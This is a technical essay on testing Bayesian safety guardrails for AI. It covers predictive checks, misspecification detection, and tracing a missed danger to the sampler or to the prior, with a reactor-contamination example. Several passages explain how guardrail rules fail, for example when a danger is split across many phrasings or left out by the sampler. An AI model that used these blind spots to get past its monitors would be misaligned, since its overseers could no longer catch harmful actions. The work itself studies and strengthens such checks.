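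Small problems barely test how well a network generalises, because training visits every object many times. On the 12 × 12 grid, da Silva and colleagues trained on a million routes, or about 7,000 per position. By contrast, in another of their experiments, Lei and colleagues trained networks on about 1.6 million routes where there were 268 million possible RNA sequences. As Shen and colleagues point out, a network for a large problem can train on only a tiny fraction of the objects, so its accuracy depends on how well it generalises to the rest.

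Tests on small Bayesian networks can also fail to show differences between training methods. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* compares three methods on networks with increasing numbers of variables. With five to eight variables, no method was consistently best. From nine variables upwards, the paper's own method, which uses a second neural network to explore, had a clear advantage. Deleu listed every diagram for five variables, which is within the range where no method was consistently best.

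One way to test coverage on a large problem is to plant known answers and count how many the sampler finds. Whitammer and colleagues trained networks to generate 120-bit sequences, which are far too numerous to list, and chose 60 target sequences that the networks were not given. Networks trained with trajectory balance came close to more of the targets, and sooner, than those trained with the other methods. The earlier test that simulates data from C alone also plants an answer. In the bit-sequence task, however, the score rises gradually as a sequence gets closer to a target, which helps the network find the target. The contaminated-reactor hypothesis may have no neighbours that fit the data fairly well, so a planted hypothesis is a fair test only if it is just as isolated.

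## How can a fault in the prior or likelihood be detected?

Tests that compare real data with data simulated from the model can reveal a fault in the prior or likelihood, even when the sampler is exact. They draw the hypotheses for the simulation from either the prior or the posterior. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can't reveal such a fault because it uses no real observations.

### Predictive checks

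A *prior predictive check* draws hypotheses from the prior, simulates a data set from each and checks whether the real data fall within the simulated range. *Simulation-Based Inference* gives the example of a simulator that predicts how far a ball will travel when thrown at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees in a light tailwind. A strong gust could carry a real ball further than any simulated one, because the likelihood leaves out gusts. Someone could also throw the ball backwards, which the prior rules out. Both throws would fail the check, but the failure alone wouldn't show whether the prior or the likelihood was wrong.

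A *posterior predictive check* uses hypotheses that already fit the data. *Bayesian model checking* (2017) sets out the procedure, which in general form is:

1. Compute the posterior for the observed data.
2. Draw a hypothesis from it.
3. Simulate a new data set of the same size from that hypothesis.
4. Compute a test quantity, such as an average or a measure of misfit, for the simulated data and for the observed data.
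5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose value is at least as extreme as the observed one.

Suppose the second plant, whose engineers never thought of contamination, also has a gas detector. It gives a positive result with probability 0.1 under A or B and 0.8 under C. The engineers run it five times and get three positive results. These results are equally probable under A and B, so the posterior stays at 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, and the guardrail still estimates the harm at 0.014.

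To check the model, the engineers simulate five detector runs from each posterior draw and count the positives. The chance of three or more is

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.0086$$

Only about 86 of 10,000 simulated data sets would have as many positives as the real one, which strongly suggests that the model is missing something. If the model had included C with its prior of 0.1, C's exact posterior probability would be 0.86, and the p-value would be 0.81.

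### Using the same data twice

A posterior predictive check is too easy to pass because it tests the posterior against the same data used to fit it. In the earlier example with $\mu$, the prior and the measurement error are both normal with variance 1. Suppose the measurement is 4. Before the measurement, the model's prediction has mean 0 and variance 2, so the chance of a value of 4 or more is 0.002. After the measurement, the posterior mean is 2, and the prediction for a repeat measurement has mean 2 and variance 1.5, so the chance of 4 or more is 0.05. Rejecting the model whenever this second probability is below 0.05 would reject a correct model only about 0.2 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent, and would also make a wrong model harder to detect.

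The remedy is to check the model against data not used to fit it. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, explain that such *held-out* checks have the intended rate of false alarms under standard conditions. When there is too little data to set some aside, the tester can leave out each observation in turn, fit the model to the rest and predict the missing one. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes this version, which produces a separate p-value for each observation.

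Held-out prediction can still miss a bad prior. After 100 measurements that average 4, the posterior mean of $\mu$ is 3.96, and the model will predict the next measurement well even though the prior made a $\mu$ of 4 very unlikely. A prior predictive check on the average would reveal the conflict. In a related experiment, Dutta and Moran fitted a model that assumed one bell-shaped cluster of hidden values to data generated from two clusters. The held-out check detected the bad prior when the simulations drew the hidden values from that prior, but missed it when they drew them from a distribution estimated from the data.

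The result also depends on the test quantity. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that a high p-value means only that one aspect of the data would be unsurprising if the model were true. How much this supports the model depends on how often a false model would get a similar result. At the second plant, a check on the average temperature might pass whether or not a contaminant is present.

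Testers can examine many aspects of the data, but some will then look odd by chance. *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024) gives an example with 303 tests, about 15 of which would fail at the 5 per cent level even if the model were right. The paper therefore combines the tests into a single p-value that accounts for how many there are.

### When a wrong model makes the sampler wrong

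A wrong model can also cause inference error in an amortized network, because training does not determine the network's output for real data that look unlike any simulation. For the ball thrown backwards, such a network can return a narrow posterior that bears little relation to the posterior for the shortest simulated throw.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured this effect and proposed a warning for it. In their system, one network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, called summaries, and a second network turns the summaries into a posterior. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. Real data that differ from the simulations should then tend to produce summaries outside the region where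 the simulated ones usually fall.

They measure the difference with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Let $z$ and $z'$ be summaries of observed data sets, $s$ and $s'$ summaries of simulated ones, and $\kappa$ a similarity score that is high for points close together. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(s, s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z, s)]$$

If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the observed summaries lie far from the simulated ones, the last average is small and the MMD is large. To set an alarm level, the tester repeatedly simulates the same number of data sets as were observed, computes the MMD each time and takes the value that only 5 per cent of these runs exceed.

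One experiment used a model of how quickly people choose between two options. The team contaminated 10 per cent of the responses with fast guesses, with slow responses like those caused by mind-wandering, or with both. They compared the network's posterior with the posterior from a long MCMC run in Stan for 100 data sets of each type. Both methods used the same model, which did not account for the contamination, so any disagreement between them was inference error.

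| Contamination | Distance between network and Stan posteriors (median) | MMD of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

Fast guesses increased the network's error about tenfold, and the warning signal rose with the error. Stan's posterior was correct for the model, but it was still wrong about the people because the model treated guesses as real decisions.

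The size of the MMD is a less reliable guide to the size of the error. In another experiment, the team trained a network to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, then gave it the digits 5 to 9. The average error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99. The digit 9 produced the largest MMD of the five new digits but the smallest error. When the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles of familiar digits had an MMD of only 0.17 but a larger error than the digit 9, whose MMD was 2.47.

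The summaries can also discard the evidence of a fault. In a test with 100 measurements of two unknown means, a network with two summaries detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong measurement variance. Under the assumed model, the two averages are enough to estimate the means, so the network did not need to keep the spread of the measurements. A network with four summaries detected the wrong variance too, but its posterior was less accurate on such data. The two-summary network avoided this inference error but not the model error. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, even the assumed model's exact posterior is only about half as wide as it should be.

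Schmitt and colleagues applied the method to German COVID-19 data from March and April 2020. The MMD was well within the normal range, and they concluded that their epidemic model was well specified for that period. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one time series. On simulated data from three altered epidemic models, the test's detection rates with a single series were 99.8, 79 and 63 per cent, so it could miss a substantial change more than a third of the time. With five series, it detected nearly all the faults.

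### A failed check with a doubtful sampler

A posterior predictive check needs posterior draws, so a bad sampler can make a good model fail the check. Suppose the first plant, whose model includes C, runs the same gas detector and gets three positives in five runs. Its sampler never produces C, so the draws are again 62.5 per cent A and 37.5 per cent B, and the p-value is again 0.0086. With the exact posterior, the p-value would have been 0.81. A failed check shows that the model and sampler together predict the data badly, but it doesn't show which is at fault.

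*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* describes a case in which the error was clearly in the sampler. A network estimated seven properties of a nerve cell from its voltage over time. The test data came from the same simulator as the training data, but with properties that were typically two standard deviations below the prior mean. The network's posterior draws produced voltage curves that looked nothing like the data. The simulator could reproduce the data, since it had generated them, and a network better trained on unusual data predicted them accurately.

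A faulty sampler can also make the check pass. In the example with a measurement of 4, suppose the sampler ignores the prior and always returns $\mu = 4$. Half of repeat measurements would then be above 4, so the p-value would be 0.5. *Simulation-Based Inference* warns that a sampler that collapses onto the best-fitting value like this can pass perfectly.

A prior predictive check avoids both mistakes because it doesn't use the sampler. At the first plant, the prior gives C a weight of 0.1, so the chance of three or more positives is 0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.0086, or about 0.10. At the second plant, where the model omits C, that chance is 0.0086. The check therefore passes the first model and fails the second. It is much weaker for a guardrail with a very broad prior, which can give some probability to almost any data.

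### What robust methods repair

Several recent methods aim to make amortized inference "robust" to a wrong model, but they don't all target the same posterior. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, distinguish three goals: the exact posterior of the assumed model, a posterior for adjusted data, and a posterior under an adjusted prior.

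Self-consistency training, which fixed the nerve-cell predictions, has the first goal. If the sampler is exact, all the importance weights for a data set are equal. During training, the network therefore also receives real data whose true parameters are unknown, draws hypotheses for each data set, and incurs a penalty equal to the variance of the logarithms of the weights.

In a test on air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, the ordinary network's posterior mean for one coefficient differed from Stan's by 0.153 on average. Self-consistency training on real data from four countries reduced the average difference to 0.012. The difference was 0.031 with eight countries and 0.001 with all 15, although in the last case the network had trained on every series in the test.

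Training with this penalty can remove much of the inference error that a wrong model causes, but the result is still the wrong model's posterior. It can also miss an omission, because the penalty uses the network's own draws. If these never include C, the weights of A and B can still be equal, which leaves nothing to correct.

Elsemüller and colleagues studied methods with the second goal. These train the network to give real and simulated data similar summaries, so that it discards features the simulator can't reproduce. The methods helped when the real data contained noise that the model left out, but could fail when the prior was wrong, because the network then discarded the data that should have corrected the prior. Discarding such data would be dangerous in a guardrail. At the second plant, the three positive detector results are hard to explain under A or B, and a method that discarded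 them would remove the only sign of contamination.

Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, accept that the model may be wrong and look for the parameter value that brings it closest to the true distribution of the data. They construct confidence sets that are valid for this value and separately test whether the model fits. The closest available hypothesis may not be close enough for a guardrail. If C is true and the model contains only A and B, then of the two, B gives the plant's original readings a probability closer to C's, but it puts the probability of harm at 0.02 instead of 0.90.

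### Missing hypotheses that leave no trace

The gas detector revealed the omission of C because C predicted very different results from A and B. The plant's original readings barely reveal it. Deleting C lowers the sum of prior times likelihood from 0.06 to 0.048, a factor of 1.25. Rescaling the priors of A and B to sum to 1 brings the evidence up to 0.053, which reduces the factor to only 1.125. No reasonable check would flag a model for giving the data a probability of 5.3 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

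Repeating the readings would eventually help detect the fault. If C were true and the engineers could collect 100 independent sets of readings, this set would come up about 12 times, compared with five or six under A or B. A posterior predictive check on that count would give a p-value of about 0.01. However, a guardrail may have to decide after the first set.

Someone who had already thought of C could compare the evidence for the two models. Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found that networks compare models better when they estimate each model's posterior and calculate the evidence from it, rather than estimating the evidence or the models' probabilities directly. But for the plant's readings, even a perfect comparison would favour the model with C by only 1.125 to 1.

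Some omissions leave no trace at all. Suppose the contaminant doesn't affect any instrument, so that C gives every possible set of readings the same probability as A. Then

$$P(A)\,P(D \mid A) + P(C)\,P(D \mid C) = \bigl(P(A) + P(C)\bigr)\,P(D \mid A)$$

A model without C that gives A a prior of 0.7 therefore predicts exactly the same data as one that gives A 0.6 and C 0.1. For the plant's readings, the evidence is 0.053 under both. The two models give very different estimates of harm, but prior checks, posterior checks and held-out prediction will give the same results for both, however many readings the engineers collect.

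| Model | Average harm | Estimate under the cautious-hypothesis rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.097 | 0.90 |
| A and B only | 0.013 | 0.02 |

The hypotheses differ only in their predictions about heating the reactor, which nobody has tried. The engineers could heat a small sample and check whether it behaves as A and B predict, even if they haven't thought of C. But a small test can't reveal a danger that appears only at full scale.

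The same problem affects quantities that vary continuously. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that adds a fixed error $\lambda$ to every measurement of a quantity $\theta$, though the real instrument has no such error. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on $\theta - \lambda$. If the true pressure in a tank is 10 bar and the simulator assumes that the gauge reads 2 bar too high, the guardrail's posterior will concentrate on 8 bar, but the guardrail will still predict every future gauge reading correctly.

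### Correcting the posterior with known cases

To find such an error, the engineers need some cases where they know the true pressure as well as the gauge reading. Ruhlmann and colleagues use a small set of these *calibration pairs* to correct a network trained on 50,000 simulations. They use flow matching, which trains a network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another. One flow turns a real observation into something the simulator might have produced, and the original network then draws parameter values for it. A second flow moves these values towards the true ones in the calibration pairs. They train the two flows together, so the second learns to compensate for the first one's errors.

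The team tried 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 pairs on four problems. In one, the simulator left out the friction that slows a pendulum. In another, the team inferred the angle of a hatch in a real wind tunnel from air pressure. The method was generally more accurate than three alternatives, especially with few pairs, and all its error measures improved with more pairs.

The correction was still imperfect with 1,000 pairs. In a separate artificial test, the team trained a classifier to tell the method's results from true pairs, where 50 per cent accuracy would be no better than guessing. The classifier was 58 per cent accurate when the real data depended on the parameters only through the simulated data, and 77 per cent accurate in one case where the real data also depended on the parameters directly. With only the first flow, the figures were 61 and 86 per cent.

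SBC can also test the model if its true values and data come from real-world calibration pairs instead of the simulator. Uneven ranks can then reveal a fault in the model as well as in the sampler. In the wind tunnel, every method that Ruhlmann and colleagues tested this way still had uneven ranks after training on 1,000 pairs. They suggest that the task may have been too hard or the number of test cases too small.

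For a guardrail, the pairs would have to include examples of the danger. If one reactor in a thousand is contaminated, even a set of 1,000 reactors with known contents has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no contaminated ones, which would leave the correction no example of contamination to learn from.

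## After a miss, can the fault be traced to the sampler or to the prior?

After an accident, investigators can often write down the dangerous hypothesis that the guardrail overlooked. If a reactor explodes and they find a contaminant in the debris, that hypothesis is C, that the contaminant was present. They can then look up the weight the model gave C and count how often the sampler produced it. This test needs no theory beyond the definitions of prior, likelihood and posterior, but it does need a computable prior and likelihood.

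### Scoring the named hypothesis

The investigators first restore the guardrail to its state at the moment of the decision, with the same data, model and network. They must leave the explosion out of the data because it had not happened when the guardrail decided. An explosion has a probability of 0.90 under C, 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B, so including it would raise C's posterior from 0.2 to 0.94. The debris matters because, even given the explosion, there is a 6 per cent chance that the contents were stable and the plant was unlucky.

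Next, they look up C's prior. If it is zero, even an exact sampler would never have produced C, so the miss involves model error. If it is positive, they multiply it by the likelihood of the readings, which gives C a score of 0.012, compared with 0.030 for A and 0.018 for B.

Comparing these scores does not require knowing the evidence. C's score is 40 per cent of A's, so an exact sampler that produced A 625 times would produce C about 250 times. The faulty sampler never produces C. Even a short run is informative, because if an exact sampler made ten draws that were each either A or C, all ten would be A only about 3 per cent of the time.

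C's share of the whole posterior is harder to find, because it does depend on the evidence. Dividing C's score by the sum of the known scores gives 0.2, but this is an upper limit, since any hypothesis missing from the list would add to the sum.

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| C has a prior of zero | Model error |
| C has a high score, but the sampler produces it far too rarely | Inference error |
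| C has a positive prior but a low likelihood | Misleading data or a wrong likelihood |
| C has a high score, and the sampler produces it often enough | The rule or its threshold |

A prior can be at fault even if it gives a hypothesis a positive probability. If inspections show that one reactor in ten is contaminated, a simplicity prior that gives C a weight of $10^{-30}$ is wrong for all practical purposes.

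Hindsight can also distort the test. "A contaminant entered through valve 7 at 3.14 pm" may fit the readings better than C does, but it is much more specific, so its prior should be much lower. The investigators should therefore score contamination in general, averaging the likelihood over the possible details, weighted by their prior probabilities.

### Misleading data or a wrong likelihood?

If the model gave the readings a likelihood of only 0.0001 under C, the posterior of C would be about 0.0002, or 1/480 of its prior. Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on misleading data that works as a significance test here. If C is true and its likelihood is right, the chance that its posterior ever falls to 1/480 of its prior is at most 1 in 480, so either the plant was very unlucky or the model describes contamination wrongly.

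The investigators are looking at this case only because something went wrong, so it is weak evidence against the likelihood. Among thousands of contaminated reactors, a few would produce readings this misleading even if the model were perfect. Readings from other contaminated reactors are better evidence. If those also look nearly impossible under C, the likelihood is wrong.

More data from the same system usually correct an error caused by an unlucky sample, but they can worsen one caused by a wrong likelihood. *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* (2026) generated data from a known four-variable diagram and analysed them with a model that included every candidate diagram but assumed straight-line relationships. When the true relationships were only slightly curved, the posterior stayed mostly on diagrams equivalent to the true one, but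 under strong curvature it confidently favoured others. A method based on leave-one-out prediction gave the true diagrams less weight than the posterior did when the curvature was weak, but that weight fell much more gradually as the curvature increased.

The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that in models with a finite number of parameters, the prior matters less as data accumulate, so a wrong likelihood causes more trouble than a wrong prior. A prior probability of zero is an exception, because no amount of data can raise the posterior above zero.

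### Replacing the sampler

The substitution test reruns the decision with a slower, trusted sampler or a full list of hypotheses and keeps everything else the same. If the guardrail now blocks the action, as it would at the first plant, the sampler's error was enough to cause the miss. At the second plant, the guardrail would still allow the action because the model omits C.

Both faults can occur in the same plant. A network trained on simulations from a model without C will probably not produce C even after the engineers add it to the model. The table gives the average harm for each combination.

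| | Sampler that never produces C | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Model without C | 0.014, allowed | 0.014, allowed |
| Model with C | 0.014, allowed | 0.191, blocked |

If a plant starts with both faults, fixing either one alone leaves the estimate at 0.014. An investigator who tried each repair separately might conclude that neither the sampler nor the model was to blame. The investigator can find the problem only by making both repairs together, and even then cannot sensibly say what share of the miss each fault caused.

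The replacement sampler must also be independent of the original. Reweighting the network's own draws, which *BayesFlow 2* suggests for unusual data, would leave C out again. An alternative that takes less computation is to list every distinct hypothesis the sampler produced, add C by hand and compute the exact posterior over that list. For the reactor, this gives the correct 0.191. In a larger problem, it would show whether C alone could have changed the decision, but would still leave out any other hypotheses the sampler missed.

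### The same fault under different rules

A sampler's error can change an average harm probability by at most the total variation distance, because at worst it moves that much probability from the most harmful hypothesis to the least harmful one. This limit does not apply to a rule that takes the highest harm probability among plausible hypotheses. If the sampler leaves out C, that rule's estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.02. It would fall just as far if C's posterior probability were 0.001, provided C still qualified as plausible under the rule.

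The choice of rule can also change the verdict of the substitution test, even when the data, model and sampler stay the same. If the guardrail averages and its threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the exact estimate of 0.191 is below the threshold, so the guardrail would have allowed the heating even with a perfect sampler. Under the cautious-hypothesis rule with the same threshold, the exact estimate is 0.90, so the guardrail would have blocked the heating if not for the sampler's error.

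The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses an average, but it measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. Small errors in probability can be large on this scale. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.00001 if the system stays silent and 0.001 if it releases the prediction, but the network estimates both at 0.00001. The network's error in probability is less than 0.001, but it misses an increase of 4.6 in the log-odds. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would release a prediction that it would have withheld using the exact posterior.

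### Failures that remain with exact inference

An experiment in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues tests guardrails with an exact sampler and a model that includes the truth. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features, each present or absent, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An action's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

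There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start. That is few enough for a computer to update the posterior exactly after every reward.

The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds about 4.1, the expected average reward of the best of the ten actions. An action with an average reward of 2 causes an explosion about 2 per cent of the time, and one with an average of 4 about 45 per cent of the time. The agent prefers high rewards, so it tends to choose dangerous actions. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every action.

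The team compared the averaging, cautious-hypothesis and credible-set rules with a "cheating" rule that has access to the hidden list. They ran 10,000 episodes and tried several thresholds.

| Rule | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no deaths at strict thresholds, but many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | No deaths at strict thresholds, frequent deaths at looser ones, and generally lower rewards than cheating |
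| Credible-set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent deaths; the extra risk raises rewards up to a point |
| Credible-set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Credible-set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because the rule rejects almost everything |
| Cautious-hypothesis | About as conservative as credible-set with a low $\alpha$ |

The deaths under the cheating rule are not misses, because a threshold of 0.1 allows any action with up to a 10 per cent chance of an explosion. Taking 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk would cause at least one explosion 93 per cent of the time. Investigators should therefore check whether the true risk was above the threshold before they look for a fault. In this experiment, they could check whether the cheating rule would also have allowed the fatal action. If it would have blocked the action,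 either the data had not yet identified the hidden list well enough or the rule being tested gave the dangerous lists too little influence.

A separate test ran 10,000 episodes with random actions and no guardrail, and measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the truth, the rule's guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed.

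That good overall figure came from the less dangerous actions, where overestimating the risk does little for safety. Among actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail's record should therefore be broken down by true risk, since the guardrail matters most on the dangerous actions.

### Planting faults on purpose

The most convincing way to test these diagnostics would be to plant a known fault, hide it from the analyst and see whether the analyst finds the right cause. The exploding bandit would suit this test well because its exact posterior is available. In one version, the sampler would never produce a hidden list in which the first feature brings a reward. In another, the prior would assign those lists zero probability. Other versions could assume the wrong variation in rewards or give the guardrail very little data, and a control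 version would have no fault.

The version with the faulty sampler and the one with the faulty prior would produce identical output, but simulation-based calibration (SBC) should separate them easily. With nine draws per replication and the first feature as the test quantity, the top rank would come up 55 per cent of the time for the faulty sampler and 10 per cent for the faulty prior.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for a guardrail. In the closest work, *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in statistical programs of the kind that language models write. Their benchmark has 200 cases with 14 types of fault. Nearly all the faults are in the model, such as using a normal distribution for data with extreme outliers. One fault, using the centred version of a hierarchical model (as in the eight-schools experiment), affects only the sampler.

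| Diagnostic | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler warnings | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out prediction | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler warnings | 62% | 2% |
| All except SBC | 88% | 2% |

SBC flagged faulty and correct programs equally often, as expected for a test that uses no real observations. The held-out check's detection rate of 88 per cent is an upper limit, because the check compared each program's predictions with those of the correct program. Without a hand-written correct program, the detection rate was between 62 and 78 per cent.

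Xu and colleagues also tried to name the fault in the 176 cases they detected. A simple set of rules chose the right category out of seven in 61 per cent of cases and ranked it in the top two in 77 per cent. The rules identified the sampler fault cleanly. Most of their mistakes came from confusing three faults that all make the predictions too narrow: data that vary more than the likelihood allows, a prior that rules out the true values, and a prior that conflicts with the data. So in this benchmark it was easier to tell a sampler fault from a model fault than to tell a prior fault from a likelihood fault.

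However, the samplers were Markov chains, which produce warnings when they get stuck, and most of the models were easy to sample. Xu and colleagues left out mixtures and Bayesian neural networks because the sampler failed even on correct programs, and the diagnostics then flagged those programs as faulty. They acknowledge that on such models a bad sampler is more likely to look like a bad model. A guardrail that weighs separate explanations of the data is much more like a mixture than like the models they tested.

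*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) introduced faults into the prior and the likelihood separately and tested two kinds of amortized sampler. Both became less accurate as either fault grew, and faults in the prior reduced accuracy more. But the study measured accuracy against the posterior of the correct model, so the score combines model error with any inference error that the wrong model caused. Computing the exact posterior of the faulty model as well would have separated the two.

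Recent work on Bayesian guardrails is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues reports no comparison between a trained network and an exact posterior. It proposes other tests, such as checking whether the network gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of the same statement. It also suggests training many networks and searching for dangerous ones at each level of training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The abstracts on the research page of LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, don't mention a check of a posterior sampler either.

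### Priors and likelihoods that nobody can look up

The direct test doesn't work if a guardrail uses a language model to generate hypotheses and rate their plausibility, because the model has no table of priors to inspect. The probability it assigns to the sentence "the reactor is contaminated" depends partly on how often people write such sentences, so it can't simply be used as the probability of contamination.

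If the prior exists only in the network's behaviour, inference error may not be well defined. The output of the sampler that never produces C is exact under the second plant's prior, which gives C no weight. An investigator who treats that as the model's real prior will call the miss a model error, while one who thinks the prior should have included C will call it an inference error. Writing down the prior before deployment would settle which of them is right. Otherwise, investigators can only check whether the network's answers to different data sets are consistent with a single prior.

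The 2026 design specifies a target posterior, but nobody can compute it exactly. A Predictor network estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer network generates unobserved facts that might be relevant, which the Predictor can average over. After an explosion, investigators could query the Predictor directly for the probability of contamination given the readings. A high probability would suggest that the Explainer had failed to generate contamination as a possibility. A low one could mean that the Predictor was far from the exact posterior, or that the exact posterior was also low. Investigators would need an independent estimate of the posterior to find out which.

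Sometimes the exact posterior doesn't define an answer either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a conditional probability of harm is undefined if the scenario it depends on has zero probability, and suggests rejecting questions whose premise has a probability below a small threshold. If a guardrail answers a question with a zero-probability premise anyway, investigators have no exact value to compare with its answer, so they can't separate the sampler's error from the prior's.

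Learned likelihoods cause a similar problem. Suppose a network estimates the likelihood of the plant's readings under C as 0.0001, when the correct value is 0.12. C would then score very low on the direct test, which would suggest misleading data or a wrong model. If the network approximates a simulator, the investigators can simulate C 100 times. The readings should come up about 12 times, which would show that the network is wrong and the simulator is not, so the fault is an inference error. If the network learned the likelihood from records, with no simulator behind it, its estimate is part of the model, and the same wrong number counts as a model error.

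### One danger with many phrasings

A guardrail that reasons in ordinary language can express C in many ways, such as "a contaminant has got in" or "the contents are impure". Bengio and colleagues note that differently written programs can also describe the same causal model, and that it can be hard to recognise when two are equivalent. If the guardrail treats each version as a separate hypothesis, C's posterior probability is split among them.

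The averaging rule is unaffected, because the shares still add up to 0.2. The other two rules can fail even with an exact sampler. Suppose the credible-set rule has an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and C splits into three equally probable phrasings. Each has a posterior of 0.067, less than a tenth of the running total of 0.867, so the rule drops all three and its estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.02. The cautious-hypothesis rule fails only when there are more phrasings. C's product of posterior and harm is 0.18 and B's is 0.006, so the rule switches to B once C has more than 30 equally probable phrasings.

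An investigator who searches the draws for one exact sentence might also wrongly conclude that the sampler missed contamination. If C has 40 equally probable phrasings, each with a posterior of 0.005, even an exact sampler has a 61 per cent chance of not producing a particular one in 100 draws. Investigators should group equivalent phrasings, then compare the group's total posterior with how often the sampler produced any member of it. The result depends on grouping the phrases correctly, which is difficult when a phrase is ambiguous. "The contents are impure" might mean a dangerous contaminant to one reader and a harmless trace of water to another.

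### Dangers that stay unnamed

All of these tests require investigators to know which danger the system missed, and an accident doesn't always reveal it. A reactor explosion may destroy the evidence or leave debris that fits several causes. Suppose the cause was either a contaminant that had a reasonable prior but that the sampler missed, or a flaw in the reactor wall that was never in the model. The miss would be an inference error in the first case and a model error in the second. Investigators could weigh the two explanations, but they could be no more certain of the type of error than of the physical cause.

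Before an accident, engineers can only test the dangers they think of. They can ask other experts for ideas or search reports of past accidents, and score each suggestion as they would score C. This may find hypotheses that the sampler missed or the model left out, but it can't show that there are no others.

The engineers could also reserve some prior weight for "something else". But a hypothesis with no content doesn't specify a probability for the readings, so it can't be scored. The engineers would have to choose both its weight after the data and its probability of harm. If they chose a weight of 0.1 and a harm of 0.9, it would add 0.09 to the average probability of harm for every action, almost enough to reach the reactor's threshold of 0.1. The guardrail would then reject nearly every action, including harmless ones.
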